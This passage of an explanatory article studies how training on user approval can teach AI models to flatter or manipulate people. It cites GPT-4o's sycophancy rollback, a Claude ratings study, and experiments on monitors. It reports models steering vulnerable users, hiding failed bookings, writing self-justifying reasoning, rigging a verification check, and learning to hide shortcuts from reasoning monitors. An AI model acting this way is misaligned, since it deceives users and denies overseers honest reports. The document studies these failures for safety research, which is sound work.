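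This manipulation would barely change average approval across all users. Even if it turned every vulnerable user's thumbs-down into a thumbs-up, approval would rise by only 2 percentage points. With approval near 50%, an auditor would need nearly 10,000 conversations from before training and as many from after to detect that rise reliably. Someone who read 100 random conversations would find two with vulnerable users on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

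The researchers could see the targeting because they had created the vulnerable users. They could show the model the same person with and without the gullible traits and compare the replies. Developers of a deployed system don't know in advance which traits to vary.

Off-the-shelf checks did badly. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ at all. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round, up to three quarters of the data. This did little to stop the harmful advice in therapy but improved the test scores, so a developer would have had more confidence in a model that was nearly as harmful.

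Using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the conversations worked better when the harm was obvious. It could detect the bad therapy and political replies, but it often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice conversations. A developer also has to run this check on the kinds of conversation used in training, because an outside auditor with different prompts may never encounter the kind of user who triggers the behaviour.

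Williams and colleagues also had the trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done in training. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even if that required misreading the user's situation. Anyone who trusted this reasoning would have concluded that the model meant well.

These results come from a simulation, and Williams and colleagues concede that their advice setting in particular was unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter as long as a small minority of real people would reward this kind of behaviour. That assumption seems modest, but a simulation can't show how many such people there are or how easily a model could recognise them. The researchers also didn't record what users believed before each conversation, so their data can't be used for a conservation test.

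### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable replies, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI made this judgement afterwards, without an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it doesn't show how much of the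 problem came from ratings.

Before the release, the model went through several checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| A test specifically for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

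OpenAI sided with the users. The trial had little chance of catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up ratings and users' choices between replies, and the new reward also came from thumbs-up ratings. If a model has learned to win approval by flattery, asking more people whether they approve will make it look better. A conservation test on approval rates would have worked no better, since approval also rises when a model really improves.

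The expert testers complained mostly about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. Still, they were judging the replies by something other than whether the replies pleased them. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

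OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with replies that people come to regret, but it helps less if the model has changed what users think, because they may be just as satisfied a month later.

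### Ratings in real conversations

The GPT-4o update involved one model over a few days. *Who's in Charge?* is a much broader study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. An automated tool rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe cases, those that could distort the user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At rates this low, even a very accurate tool could produce mostly false alarms.

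In some conversations Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that somebody was persecuting them. In others it judged partners and relatives it knew only from the user's account, or wrote romantic messages that people seem to have sent word for word. Some of those people later told Claude they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers then looked at a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations that the tool flagged as moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A developer that trained on these ratings without correction would reward the conversations its own tool had flagged.

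The study can't show that Claude got the higher ratings by distorting anything. People who want someone to make decisions for them may both seek out these conversations and click thumbs-up readily, and the researchers acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer. They mainly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next. Some users in the main sample regretted what they had done, but that doesn't show that anyone regretted a conversation they had rated highly.

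Developers don't usually train on raw ratings, so the researchers also examined a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On artificial test prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user. Flagged conversations became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but a change in who leaves ratings could explain the increase.

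Laboratories now test models for harmful manipulation before release, but these tests seem to be aimed at misuse rather than at models that manipulate their own raters. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation, like cyberattacks, as one of four areas of severe risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses manipulation as a misuse risk and covers cheating and "specification gaming" (meeting the letter of a goal but not its purpose) separately, under alignment. A test for misuse measures what somebody could achieve by using the model to manipulate others. A model could be bad at this and still have learned to flatter the people who rate it, as the small models in the 2024 experiments did.

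### Training against the detector

If a detector works, developers will be tempted to use it in training. Williams and colleagues did this by having their judge remove harmful conversations from the data before each round. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The user still never heard about the error, and the new behaviour was harder for the judge to spot.

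The same thing can happen to a model's written reasoning, which has become a useful place to look for cheating. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, describes how one of the company's advanced models wrote in its reasoning during training that it could "fudge" a task by making a verification function always return true. Another model reading the reasoning caught it. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentator thezvi stresses the paper's warning that under enough pressure in training, models learn to write reasoning that hides their intent. He advises training only on the final result and never on whatever is used to find out how the model got there.

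Google has estimated what happens when training acts on a model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. They come from a small existing run that didn't contribute to any released model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the words the model used, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

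The problem looks worse when these figures are combined than it does from any one of them. If the 26% rise is a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, then every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46, roughly quadrupling. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

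Google could tell the difference because it had a second measure, taken from the solutions, that didn't depend on what the model wrote about them. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so this pressure was probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains why this keeps happening. Suppose a model earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. The model gains 1 point by breaking the rule and loses 5 if it is caught. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, breaking the rule yields an average of 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 points, so training discourages it. If the model gets better at avoiding notice and the monitor catches only 10%, the average rises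 to +0.5, and training encourages it. More training can therefore make the model less safe even though nobody has changed the rules, the penalty or the monitor.

Baum argues that better monitors help but don't solve the problem, because the model keeps adapting to them. Separate safety training may not solve it either if the model can tell when it is in safety training and follows the rules only then. A larger penalty would work in this example, since at 11 points even a 10% risk of getting caught isn't worth taking. But it would also penalize the model more for each false alarm, and the model could respond by refusing to do anything that might set off the monitor.

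Developers can keep a detector out of training and use it only to inspect the finished model. This is safer than training against the detector, but retraining until a version passes still selects for models the detector misses. Suppose a detector misses one manipulative model in ten, and every version the developer trains is manipulative. If the misses are independent, the developer has a 65% chance of releasing a manipulative model within ten attempts.

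A conservation test would be open to the same pressure. In the first of Wen and colleagues' question-answering runs, average approval rose by 6 points because wrong answers gained more approvals than right answers lost. If a developer had penalised the model for that rise, the model could have removed it by defending its right answers less convincingly. Average approval would then have returned to where it was before training, but evaluators' mistakes would have risen by 21.6 points instead of 15.6.
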